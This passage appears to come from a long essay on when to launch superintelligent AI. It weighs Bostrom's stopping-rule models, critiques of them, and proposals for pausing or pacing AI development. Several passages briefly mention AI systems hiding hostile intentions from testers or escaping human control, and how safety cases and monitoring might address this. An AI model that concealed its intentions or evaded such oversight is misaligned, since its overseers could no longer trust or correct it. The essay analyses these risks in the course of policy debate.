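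If MacAskill is right, decisions made around the launch could have permanent effects. That would answer Barnett's doubt about whether anything lasts, but not the doubt about whether delay would help, because a pause might give people time to choose better values or give a dictator time to make bad ones permanent.

### Better successors as well as safer ones

A civilisation could also wait because it hopes to build better successors. Suppose research has made a catastrophic launch almost impossible, and a launch today would produce a good future. A launch next year might produce a slightly better one, with wiser successors or a fairer division of the galaxies. The civilisation could have the same reason to wait every year, even with almost no launch risk left to reduce.

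Call the expected value of a successful launch its *quality*. Once the launch risk is negligible, waiting pays only while

(yearly growth in quality) / (quality) > c.

If successor quality grows by 0.2% a year and waiting loses 0.1% a year, a later launch is always better, and a civilisation that follows the rule never launches. Landesman's charitable trust has the same problem, with a growing fund instead of improving successors.

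If growth slows in percentage terms, the best wait is finite even when quality has no ceiling. For example, if each year adds 1% of today's quality and the yearly loss is 0.1%, the best wait is 900 years. Quality is then ten times today's level. If the loss comes only from background risk, a civilisation has about a 41% chance of surviving that long.

The wait can be shorter if quality has a ceiling. Suppose a launch today would achieve 10% of the best possible value, and each year of work closes 1% of the remaining gap. The civilisation should launch after about 229 years, when quality has reached 91%. If cosmic expansion is the only loss from waiting, it should launch after about 1,760 years, when there is almost nothing left to improve.

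MacAskill thinks there is much to improve. For illustration, he supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, but that its future if it survives will be only 10% as good as the best it could feasibly achieve. Eliminating the danger would then gain 2% of the best feasible value, whereas making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%, or 36 times as much. Even raising quality from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as eliminating the danger. At a yearly loss of 0.1%, that improvement would justify a delay of up to 223 years, the same limit as for removing a 20% launch risk entirely.

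The figure is as low as 10% because, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue, one mistake could ruin even a free, rich and peaceful future. A society might treat conscious software as property, or settle one galaxy when it could have settled 20 billion. They suggest treating the future's value as the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity. With five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only about 0.03.

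This model makes the debatable assumption that success in one respect can't make up for failure in another. Under a moral view that caps value at a low level, many different futures could be nearly perfect. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider such views but find most of them either implausible or demanding in some other way. For example, if a view counts good and bad separately and caps only the good at a low level, a tiny proportion of suffering across billions of galaxies could outweigh all the good possible under that view.

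Even if there is a limit to how good things can get, people who keep raising their standards will keep waiting. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare a nearly ideal future to the mirage of an oasis, which recedes as travellers approach it. People who reached today's idea of utopia would get used to it and notice new faults. They therefore use a fixed standard, defining the "best feasible future" as one at least as good as the top 0.01% of those that could happen. They also warn that a society too anxious about moral mistakes could become oppressive, in which case waiting would make its eventual successors worse.

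MacAskill's argument supports working on quality, but not necessarily delaying the launch to do so. He is unsure how much anyone can improve the long-term future, and much of that improvement might be possible after the launch. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, proposes building successors that keep examining their values and change them for good reasons. Humanity would not have to settle every moral question before the launch, because its successors could continue the work.

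Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future not guided by any moral aim would have less than 10% of the value of one guided by a compromise between reasonable moral views, and that the compromise future would have less than 10% of the value of the best one. If so, choosing successors that can reach the best future could make the future more than a hundred times as valuable. If each year of delay loses 0.1% of the future's value, that gain would justify waiting up to about 4,600 years. But once such successors exist, there is little reason to wait for people to improve them further.

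Bentham's Bulldog would hand most important decisions to AI systems only once they met several conditions. There should be strong evidence that they aren't hiding hostile plans, and they should have stable preferences but remain open to moral arguments. They should also have proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company. A civilisation could use conditions like these to decide when its successors were good enough, without first working out what a perfect future would be.

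Philosophical ability would be harder to test. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AI systems are better at philosophy than the best humans, but philosophers disagree about many of the questions that matter most. They might approve a system that argues brilliantly for the wrong values. A launch could also make some decisions irreversible before the successors had finished thinking. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect the first wave of space settlement to claim almost all the resources that will ever be available, so if the successors divided the galaxies badly, they might not be able to correct the mistake even if they later recognised it.

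## How the answer changes when living people count

Most of today's adults would die during a 60-year wait, even though 60 years is negligible compared with a billion-year future. About 170,000 people die every day, and those deaths have so far had almost no weight in the stopping rule. In his 2026 paper, Bostrom considers when people now alive should want superintelligence launched, judging only by how long and how well they can expect to live. He left the impersonal analysis for future work, so the paper is not a retraction of his 2003 argument for patience.

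### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching at once and never launching. The average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. He supposes that superintelligence would deliver treatments that hold everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the rate for healthy young adults in rich countries. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy as long as

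(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. He likens the launch to risky heart surgery. The patient might die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will be fatal.

When a reader took this to mean that a 97% risk was acceptable, Bostrom replied that the comparison shows only which choice gives more expected years of life. It doesn't account for who gets those years, whether people value their thousandth year as much as their fiftieth, or the option of launching later at a lower risk.

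The 97% break-even risk also depends heavily on how many years the treatments add. If they added only 20, it would be 33%. Another reader worried that only the very rich would get the treatments. If just 3,000 billionaires gained the extra centuries, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours, so almost no risk would be worth taking.

### The stopping rule for a living person

Bostrom next lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch and m₁ the rate after a successful one. Let k be the continuous rate of safety progress, which is the same thing as γ. If research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year, k is −ln(0.95), or about 5.1%. With a launch after t years, a person can expect to live another

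(1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t)) / m₁

years. The first part counts life before the launch. The second counts the years after it, which people get only if they survive both the wait and the launch.

Waiting slightly longer makes the launch safer, at a rate of k × p, and each bit of safety protects 1/m₁ years of life. It also gives people a little more life before the launch. Against this, some of them die during the extra wait and lose what a successful launch would have given them. The gains and the loss balance when

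k × p / m₁ + 1 = m₀ × (1 − p) / m₁,

which rearranges to

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (k + m₀).

The formula in Bostrom's appendix puts the best date exactly when the risk falls to this level. If safety research achieves nothing, k is zero and the threshold is 1 − m₁/m₀, which is again 97%.

He sets m₀ at 2.5% a year, to match a life expectancy of 40 years, and m₁ at 0.07%. If the launch risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch for people now alive is after about 9 years, when the risk is about 32%. Under the impersonal rule, with a background risk of 0.1% a year, the best time is after about 64 years, when the launch risk is about 2%.

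These are nearly the same rule, because m₁ is so small that the threshold is close to m₀ / (m₀ + k), which is the earlier stopping rule with people's own death rate as the loss from waiting. In Bostrom's model, a living person loses about 2.5% of their prospects with each year of delay, 25 times what a civilisation loses at a background risk of 0.1%. The two views would differ much less if safety research went quickly. If it removed 90% of the remaining risk each year, the best wait would be 1.7 years for living people and 3.1 years for a civilisation.

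Bostrom concedes that he picked the 1,400-year figure somewhat arbitrarily, but a larger one would hardly change the result. If a successful launch ended death altogether, the nine-year wait would shrink by only about seven months. But if it added only 20 years of life instead of 1,360, the best wait would be about 30 years.

The death rate of 2.5% is harder to defend. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 62 million people die each year, which is only 0.8% of the world's eight billion. The model gets its higher figure by assuming that everyone has the same chance of dying each year, whatever their age. With a rate of 0.8%, the rule would set the launch after about 27 years, at a risk of about 12%. Waiting 27 years is too long, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, but the result suggests that nine years is too early.

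Death is also the worst outcome in the model. Some of the paper's readers fear that AI, or the people who control it, could keep humans alive in permanent servitude or torment. If a failed launch would be as bad for people as a successful one would be good, the threshold halves to about 16% and the best wait rises from 9 years to 22. But a takeover might also leave many people alive and well, and the model counts only the risk of being killed. Bostrom therefore thinks the tolerable chance of a *misaligned* superintelligence, one that doesn't share human goals, could be higher than 97%.

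### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom adds three complications in turn. The table gives his results when research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Best wait from 20% risk | Best wait from 50% risk | Risk at launch, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| People want only more years of life | 8 months | 9.4 years | 19% |
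| They discount later years by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15% |
| Life after launch is twice as good | none | 6.7 years | 25% |
| They are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 21% |

Discounting the future lengthens the wait at first because most of the benefits of a launch are centuries away, while the years it puts at risk are close. If life after launch is much better than life now, discounting can instead shorten the wait, because an impatient person wants the better life to start soon.

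Even if that life were infinitely good, it would not justify launching regardless of the risk. With the discount rate and pace of research in the table, waiting would still be better while the risk was above 34%, because people who wait can still have that life later, with better odds.

Aversion to risk favours caution, though its effect is modest. Few people would accept a coin toss that doubled their remaining years on heads and killed them on tails. Bostrom models this by making each extra year count for less the longer a life already is, using health economists' estimates from people's choices.

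The results are much less stable when safety research is very slow. Suppose it removes only 0.1% of the remaining risk each year and the launch risk starts at 50%. If people don't discount the future, they should launch at once. With a 3% discount rate, and life after launch no better than before, the best wait is 142 years. Nobody now alive is likely to live that long, so for them this is the same as never launching.

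### Who can afford to wait

The best launch date for a particular person can be far from the average. Suppose again that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, and treat each person's death rate as constant. Someone with ten years left should want a launch immediately. Someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 15 years, until the risk is 23%. People who are poor or miserable also have reason to want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and more to gain.

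Many moral theories give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. Bostrom argues that this favours an earlier launch, since the old and the sick are badly off and least able to wait for better odds. He doubts that having already had their share of life gives the old a weaker claim than the young. Suppose a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they get a treatment that lets them live to 50, and there is only one dose. The younger one doesn't seem to have the stronger claim.

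A view Bostrom calls the "full cup" would justify a much longer wait. It holds that dying before about 70 is bad, but living far beyond that adds little. The young would have much to lose from a failed launch, and nobody would gain much from extra centuries. Bostrom replies that extra years seem unattractive in old age because of illness, loneliness and lost abilities, many of which superintelligence might remedy. Even now, old people value their lives more than others tend to assume. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

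### Whether the model would postpone the launch forever

One reader suspected that following the calculation would mean never launching. Suppose the best wait is three years. A year later, the people then alive will still have about 40 years left on average, so the best wait will apparently be three years again, and so on each year.

This leaves out the fall in risk. In the example that starts at 50%, the risk after five years is about 39%. The threshold is still 32%, because neither the death rates nor the pace of research has changed. The remaining wait is a little under four years, as the original plan implied. Babies born in the meantime make no difference, because in the model they have the same death rate as everyone else.

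People could still delay repeatedly if they kept expecting 5% progress and never got it. Once they accepted that research had stalled, the threshold would jump to 97% and they would launch at once, which may be no more reassuring than repeated delay.

Medical progress without superintelligence could be a more reasonable ground for postponing the launch. If it halved the death rate, the threshold would fall to 18% and the best wait would rise from 9 years to 19. If it cut the death rate to 0.07%, the threshold would be zero, and people who wanted only longer lives would never have a reason to launch. Bostrom notes that they might still launch eventually if it would make their lives better, they were somewhat impatient and safety kept improving. So a person-affecting view rules out waiting forever only while people are missing out on a better life or dying of things that AI successors could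 prevent.

### The same odds with known victims

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the launch risk can also stand for the expected share of people who die. A 32% chance of killing everyone then counts the same as certainly killing 32% of people, or about 2.6 billion, so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. A reader pointed out that almost everyone would find the second option monstrous. Yet anyone who cares even slightly about later generations should prefer it to the first, because the survivors could have children and rebuild. Rendall reports that the philosopher Derek Parfit similarly held that a nuclear war that killed 100% of the world's population would be far worse than one that killed 99%.

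Bostrom answered that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected number of deaths is the same. He added that a lottery would give everyone equal chances but leave some people dead and others with centuries of life, and some egalitarians object to unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances.

The first reply defends bystanders better than it defends the developer, because releasing a system with a known 32% chance of killing everyone is more than letting technology advance. The second reply identifies a real difference, but it would be strange if the deaths of the remaining 68% improved the outcome by making it more equal. Risky surgery is acceptable and the lottery monstrous mainly because only the surgery patient has agreed to the risk.

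### What living people actually want

Consent is central to Häggström's objections in *Full speed ahead!*. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, which even he thinks might go too far. Bostrom's paper doesn't discuss consent, and Häggström finds the omission shockingly elitist.

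His other complaint is that the paper mostly counts people's well-being and not their wishes. If you asked ordinary people what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, he expects they would find the question absurd rather than answer 95%, 20% or even 1%. The researcher Jan Kulveit similarly objected that people want their children to have happy lives, want the world not to end, and may want to live in a world they understand.

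Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes. He thinks concern for family roughly cancels out, since old people who care about their grandchildren have a reason to wait and young people who care about their grandparents have a reason to hurry. He admitted that a wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he had "lamely" set aside. He also said that a surgery patient can make the final decision and still want someone to work out the odds.

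That cancelling is less convincing than it looks because it covers only relatives who are already alive. Many people also hope for grandchildren who don't exist yet. Another critic asked how a politician would react if everyone in the world became infertile but otherwise lived happily to the end of their lives. Most politicians would surely call it a catastrophe, though on Bostrom's measure almost nothing would have gone wrong.

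That shows people care about humanity's survival, but not how much they would give up for it. A reader who welcomed the paper cited falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest terms. Bostrom similarly thinks governments act more as if they serve their current citizens than all possible future people.

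Häggström also accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. In the paper, Bostrom presents surgery as the right comparison for superintelligence, but if anyone objects that this is reckless, he can say that he was only exploring one moral view. When readers raised the same worry, Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He accepted that people might well quote the paper carelessly. His warning in the paper that its models don't support any particular policy is reasonable, but "swift to harbor, slow to berth" is much easier to remember.

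### How much safety a year of delay has to buy

Someone who gives priority to people now alive can still favor some delay. Barnett, who holds this view, would accept a one-year delay to cut extinction risk by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay to cut it by one.

Counting living people can favor either delaying AI or building it sooner, depending on how much each year of delay reduces the risk of extinction. With eight billion people alive, a ten-point cut in that risk saves 800 million lives on average, while about 62 million people die in a year. A one-point cut saves 80 million. Barnett estimates that a decade of delay would mean nearly a billion deaths that AI might have prevented. That seems high, since 170,000 deaths a day come to about 620 million in ten years and AI would not prevent all of them, but the number is still far more than 80 million. Delay breaks even if it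 cuts the risk by roughly 0.8 percentage points a year.

Someone who takes the impersonal view might also refuse the ten-year delay. If the background risk is 0.1% a year, waiting a decade carries a roughly 1% chance of catastrophe, which cancels the delay's one-percentage-point cut in risk. At the superforecasters' 0.008%, the delay would be well worth it. The impersonal answer therefore depends on how dangerous the world is without AI, whereas Barnett's depends mainly on how many people die of ordinary causes.

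### Giving weight to both views

Many people will see some merit in both views. One compromise is to decide how much of their own prospects living people should give up for later generations. A reader of the paper applied this to Bostrom's model, starting with a 20% launch risk that falls by a tenth each year. The best wait for people now alive is eight months, which leaves a launch risk of 19% and gives them a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If they accept 10% less, they can wait 11 years, which cuts the risk to about 6% and still gives them about 1,000 years. If they give up half, the wait is at least 28 years in every case in Bostrom's first timing table.

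Another approach is to weight each view by how likely one thinks it is to be right. Suppose a guaranteed success today scores 1 on both views, and every other launch date is scored in proportion. In the example that starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the launch date with the highest weighted average score is as follows.

| Weight on the impersonal view | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
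| 0% | 9 years | 32% |
| 10% | 10 or 11 years | 29% |
| 50% | 23 years | 16% |
| 90% | 54 years | 3% |
| 100% | 64 years | 2% |

This answer depends heavily on the scoring, which treats a successful launch as equally important on both views. Counting years of life instead gives a very different answer. Eight billion people living 1,400 years each would have about 10¹³ years in total. The 10¹⁴ future people that Greaves and colleagues expect would have about 700 times as many, even with ordinary lifespans. Someone who gave the impersonal view only a 1% chance of being right would still give it about seven times as much weight as the other view. With Bostrom's estimates for the supercluster, living people would hardly count.

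On the *total view*, the best future is the one with the greatest sum of well-being across all lives. In *Critical-Set Views, Biographical Identity, and the Long Term*, Thornley argues for the more moderate conclusion that people who become more confident in this view should shift more of their effort towards humanity's long-term survival. They could still devote some effort to people alive today.

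Bostrom suggests giving the person-affecting view seats in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which each moral view is represented according to how plausible it is. The delegates bargain, so the number of lives at stake doesn't settle the vote by itself. They might find a better deal than a date halfway between the ones they prefer. Delegates for future generations want a long wait and delegates for the living want fewer people to die during it, so both could vote for a longer pause combined with a large medical research programme. If the research halved the death rate, the living would themselves prefer to wait 19 years instead of 9.

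## Whether a pause can be made to end

A longer pause is worth having for people now alive only if it ends within their lifetimes. The calculations so far have assumed a single decision-maker who works out the best launch date and keeps to it. In practice, governments and companies would run the pause. They might extend it long after the risk had fallen, or lose control of it within months.

### How a temporary pause could become permanent

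In 2023, Barnett argued that a pause could last indefinitely without anyone choosing that outcome. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that would hold back advanced AI for more than ten years and have no fixed expiry date. Governments might pass an open-ended ban, but they might also keep extending a short one, or tighten the rules until nobody could comply. He compared the last case to nuclear power in the United States, where building a plant is legal but capacity has hardly grown since 1990.

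Much of Barnett's argument concerns the burden of proof. Many people fear that an AI system could hide its intentions even under close examination, in which case passing every test would not prove it safe. Governments might lift the pause only when a developer has proved a system safe. Barnett doubts that anyone could do so within decades without an extraordinary breakthrough in reading what goes on inside AI systems.

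Resuming development would also look more dangerous the longer people waited. Computing power would keep getting cheaper during the pause, so developers could build far stronger systems almost as soon as it ended. A government that foresaw this jump in capability might extend the pause, which would make the eventual jump larger. It could lift the limits in stages instead, but Barnett thinks lifting them slowly enough would have much the same effect as an indefinite ban.

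The ban would attract supporters who cared little about launch risk, such as workers whose jobs AI threatened and people who preferred the world as it was. These supporters would still want the ban even if safety research reduced the risk enough for the stopping rule to favour a launch.

### How earlier moratoria ended

Barnett gives the pause on recombinant DNA research as an example of one that ended quickly. In 1974, biologists voluntarily stopped some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. In February 1975 they met at Asilomar in California, agreed on precautions to match the danger of each type of experiment, and soon went back to work. The people who had called for the pause wanted to resume, and they could test their precautions on microbes in a laboratory. With AI, the people who want to resume would mostly be different from those who wanted the pause, and nobody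 can test a launch on a small scale.

He also mentions the US moratorium on gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. The government stopped funding some of this work in 2014 and started again in 2017, once it had a process for reviewing individual proposals. In both cases, regulators or scientists could approve one kind of experiment at a time without having to declare the whole field safe.

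Germany is a better example for his argument. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the government announced a three-month moratorium on its nuclear policy, and within months parliament voted to close every reactor. But Germany had legislated a nuclear phase-out in 2002 and only postponed it in 2010. The moratorium gave a long-established movement the chance to restore the phase-out. This supports Barnett's point about organised interests more than the idea that pauses continue on their own.

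The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed within weeks. Barnett counts it as a moratorium that lasted, because a treaty made it law in 1963. But that treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, under water and in space. Governments could still test underground and keep developing weapons, so the lasting ban restricted them much less than a halt to AI would.

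The bans on human cloning may be the most worrying precedent for anyone who eventually wants AI successors. People object to cloning on moral as well as safety grounds, so better evidence of safety might never be enough to lift the bans. Many people could come to have similar moral objections to AI systems that take over humanity's role.

### Whether anyone could enforce a long pause

A pause could also end too soon. Barnett points to tax havens, which survive because a country with lower taxes attracts money from the others. Breaking an AI pause might pay far better, and he thinks a country that did so could perhaps become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

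Cheaper training would make it easier to cheat on a pause. Barnett expected that people would eventually be able to train human-level AI with about 10²⁴ operations, which cost roughly $1 million in 2023. The price of computing had halved every two to three years since 1945, so even a ban that made hardware ten times as expensive might add only about a decade of delay. Better algorithms had also been halving the computation needed for image recognition about every nine months. If both trends continued despite the ban, they would offset the tenfold price increase in about two years.

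Because small groups can improve algorithms with modest experiments, Barnett thought that halting this progress would require worldwide monitoring and limits on what people usually regard as free speech. He concluded, with some uncertainty, that keeping up a pause for more than a few decades would plausibly take a global police state, and that the damage to institutions and culture might remain after it ended.

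One supporter of a pause replied that countries would almost certainly abandon it before they accepted such a regime. This answers the fear of tyranny well, but it implies that a very long pause would probably fail. The same supporter thought a pause could do most of its good without being indefinite. Another supporter compared a moratorium to a ban on nuclear tests that leaves laboratories free to study nuclear power. Under this kind of moratorium, research would continue, and regulators could permit particular systems once experts judged them safe. Barnett did not object to permanent rules that blocked only dangerous AI, but said a moratorium normally means not building the technology at all until it ends.

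The most detailed plan for a halt relies mainly on monitoring chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes banning training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and requiring approval for those that use more than 10²². Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and training the most advanced models takes thousands of chips, so inspectors could leave ordinary computer users alone.

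The plan would still restrict research, and inspectors would check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan creates some risk of authoritarian abuse, though they think the present race creates more. Their upper limit happens to match Barnett's figure for human-level AI, so the plan depends heavily on the research restrictions. If algorithms kept improving at the nine-month pace, a task that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take only 10²² in about five years, and developers would no longer need approval for it. The treaty's governing council could lower the limits, but it would then have to monitor many more computers.

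Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, supports restraint but has a similar worry. Governments can monitor chips more easily than ideas, so any computing power they don't control becomes more useful as algorithms improve. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, thinks this could severely limit how long a halt can last.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An agreement with China might allow a pause of a couple of years if nobody enforced it in other countries. The stopping rule gave a pause of 30 years in the example with a background risk of 0.1%, so a pause that long would need almost every country capable of advanced AI to take part.

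### Rules for ending a pause

Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", or halting progress, from "green-lighting", or approving further steps once they are safe enough. Green-lighting is harder to design. Countries that jointly evaluate a new system may have to show one another its algorithms, which they would rather keep secret. They could agree to halt first and design the approval process later, but if the halt doesn't fully stop progress, they may need that process very soon.

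Governments could use several kinds of stopping rule, and each can fail by ending the pause too early or too late.

| Rule | What ends the pause | Who decides | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | The date arrives | Whoever sets the date | AI is still too dangerous, or lawmakers postpone the date |
| Risk threshold | The estimated launch risk falls to a set level | Whoever makes the estimate | The estimate is wrong, or the risk never falls that far |
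| Proof of safety | A developer proves that a system is safe | Auditors or a regulator | Nobody can supply the proof, or auditors accept a weak one |
| Scientific consensus and public consent | Most experts and most of the public agree | No single body | One group holds out, or people dispute whether it has agreed |
| Renewable term | The term runs out and nobody renews it | A legislature or treaty council | Renewal becomes routine, or political deadlock ends the pause early |

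A fixed date is the only rule that requires no judgement when the date arrives, but whoever sets it has to guess how fast safety research will progress. In the earlier examples, modest changes in that pace moved the best launch date by decades.

Barnett expects that requiring proof of safety would create a pause that nobody can end. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, is more worried that auditors will approve dangerous systems. Westover considers a rule under which companies must convince outside auditors that a model will neither cause harm nor escape human control. Nobody yet knows, even in theory, how to argue this convincingly for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so the auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements while companies pressed them for approval. Westover lists an overlong pause as a more minor concern.

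Barnett and Westover agree that nobody can yet prove such systems safe. They expect opposite results because they imagine different pressures on decision-makers. A frightened public could make every proof seem inadequate, while a commercial or military race could make a weak proof seem good enough. With a risk threshold, the same pressures could distort the estimate of the risk, but a threshold at least allows a launch while some danger remains.

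Whether a pause with a renewable term ends depends largely on what happens if nobody acts. In 1982, the International Whaling Commission voted to halt commercial whaling and to review the decision by 1990. The halt is still in force because ending it takes a three-quarters majority. The US ban on assault weapons, which Congress passed in 1994, was set to expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it, and it lapsed in 2004.

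Such a default prevents an accidental permanent ban, but it can produce a launch date that has little to do with safety. If a legislature has a 90% chance of renewing a five-year pause each time, the pause will last 50 years on average, but it has a 10% chance of ending after the first five years, however dangerous AI still is.

Lawmakers could improve on this by renewing the pause only if they expected another term to remove more risk than it added. With a launch risk of 20% and a background risk of 0.1% a year, researchers would have to lower the launch risk by at least 0.4 percentage points to justify another five-year term. Nobody can measure the risk that precisely, so the decision would still require judgement. But supporters of another term would have to say what they expected it to achieve, and if research stalled, they would struggle to hide it after a few terms.

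### Bans with conditions attached

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against extreme risks from technology, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until most scientists agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public firmly supports doing so. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Hardin 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*).

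Russell is right that the statement describes circumstances in which the ban could end. But it only rules out lifting the ban before both conditions hold and doesn't require anyone to lift it afterwards. It also doesn't specify how broad the consensus must be or who would decide that it has been reached. Experts are far from agreement now. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

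The signatories also seem to want different things. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, talks about how to "safely advance toward superintelligence", while the actor Stephen Fry sees no need to pursue it. Fry could presumably still oppose it after Bengio was satisfied. Public consent might be easier to establish than scientific consensus, because governments can hold referendums. In a US poll that the institute released with the statement, 64% said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. This suggests that many people would be open to changing their minds, but not that they would vote for a launch.

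Yudkowsky and Soares offer sample wording for a global ban in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their treaty would have unlimited duration, like the 1963 test-ban treaty, which any country may leave with three months' notice. The ban would therefore continue until somebody acted to end it, which makes a condition for ending it more important. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares want a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity through the eventual transition. This gives some idea of what humanity would be waiting for, but it doesn't explain how anyone would know that the team had succeeded.

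The agreement from Scher and colleagues has a clearer decision-maker, because a council led by the United States and China would govern it. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, and want to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people can develop it safely. The parties could change the limits on training while the agreement was in force, so the council could end the pause gradually by raising them. But it has no test for when to do so. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) warns of catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI "using present methods", which suggests waiting for better methods but leaves the council to judge whether new ones are good enough.

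### The company proposals of November 2026

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wants to slow AI development without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not say what would lead it to resume.

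Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, by at least six weeks. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that the company had set itself a higher standard of alignment and security and needed time to reach it. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the delay runs from November to January, but that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

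Anthropic can use this stopping rule because it has a planned date and a standard to judge itself by. The rule is much less useful to outsiders. One reader asked how anyone could tell the delay from a normal gap between training runs, when the company might be refining models it had already pretrained.

The delay may also do little to postpone dangerous AI, because Anthropic's other research continues. The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

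Another of Amodei's measures has the clearest ending. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Nobody has to certify anything for the wait to end, but it ends even if those two weeks reveal nothing about the model's safety. Lifland estimates that continuing this practice while AI increasingly speeds up its own development would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. The 14-day wait matters more than the six-week delay because it recurs with each new model.

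Amodei would like legislation to require a similar wait, initially 60 to 90 days, that a government agency could extend substantially. Lifland expects this to delay the first of the same two milestones by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The wait would end unless the agency stepped in, which is a sensible default. But if the agency could extend it repeatedly, there would again be a danger of renewal becoming routine.

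Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States negotiates with China. The pause would ideally last until people knew with high confidence how to build dangerous AI systems safely. But if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race ahead, Lifland would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. This plan covers the possibility that the pause fails. But resuming because China seems determined to race could force a launch at a high risk, and governments often misjudge what their rivals intend.

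On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which the company's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" but propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable, as Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

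For a long transition, this approach has an advantage over a single launch decision because developers could learn from each step before taking the next. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor the models, which researchers can at least investigate. But Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. The writer Stephen Downes dismisses the proposal as "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits" in *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post.

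Downes is too harsh about the principle, since a limit that moves only when independent judges are satisfied could hold a company back for a long time. But without such judges, companies would decide for themselves when their safeguards were adequate, and Westover's worry about weak safety arguments would fully apply. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. If nobody ever found adequate safeguards, they would have to stop permanently to keep that promise.

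## Whether never building AI successors is a coherent or attractive choice

Relinquishment would rule out AI successors permanently, whereas most people who want to halt AI development leave open the possibility of resuming it. Sharpe (2025), in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, would hold off "until we're far more confident in its safety", a delay of unknown length. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates to an Inhuman Future*, writes that people should not build AI that outperforms humans in general, "Not now, perhaps not ever". He proposes an indefinite limit on the computing power developers may use, but a later government could raise that limit.

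### What people would have to give up

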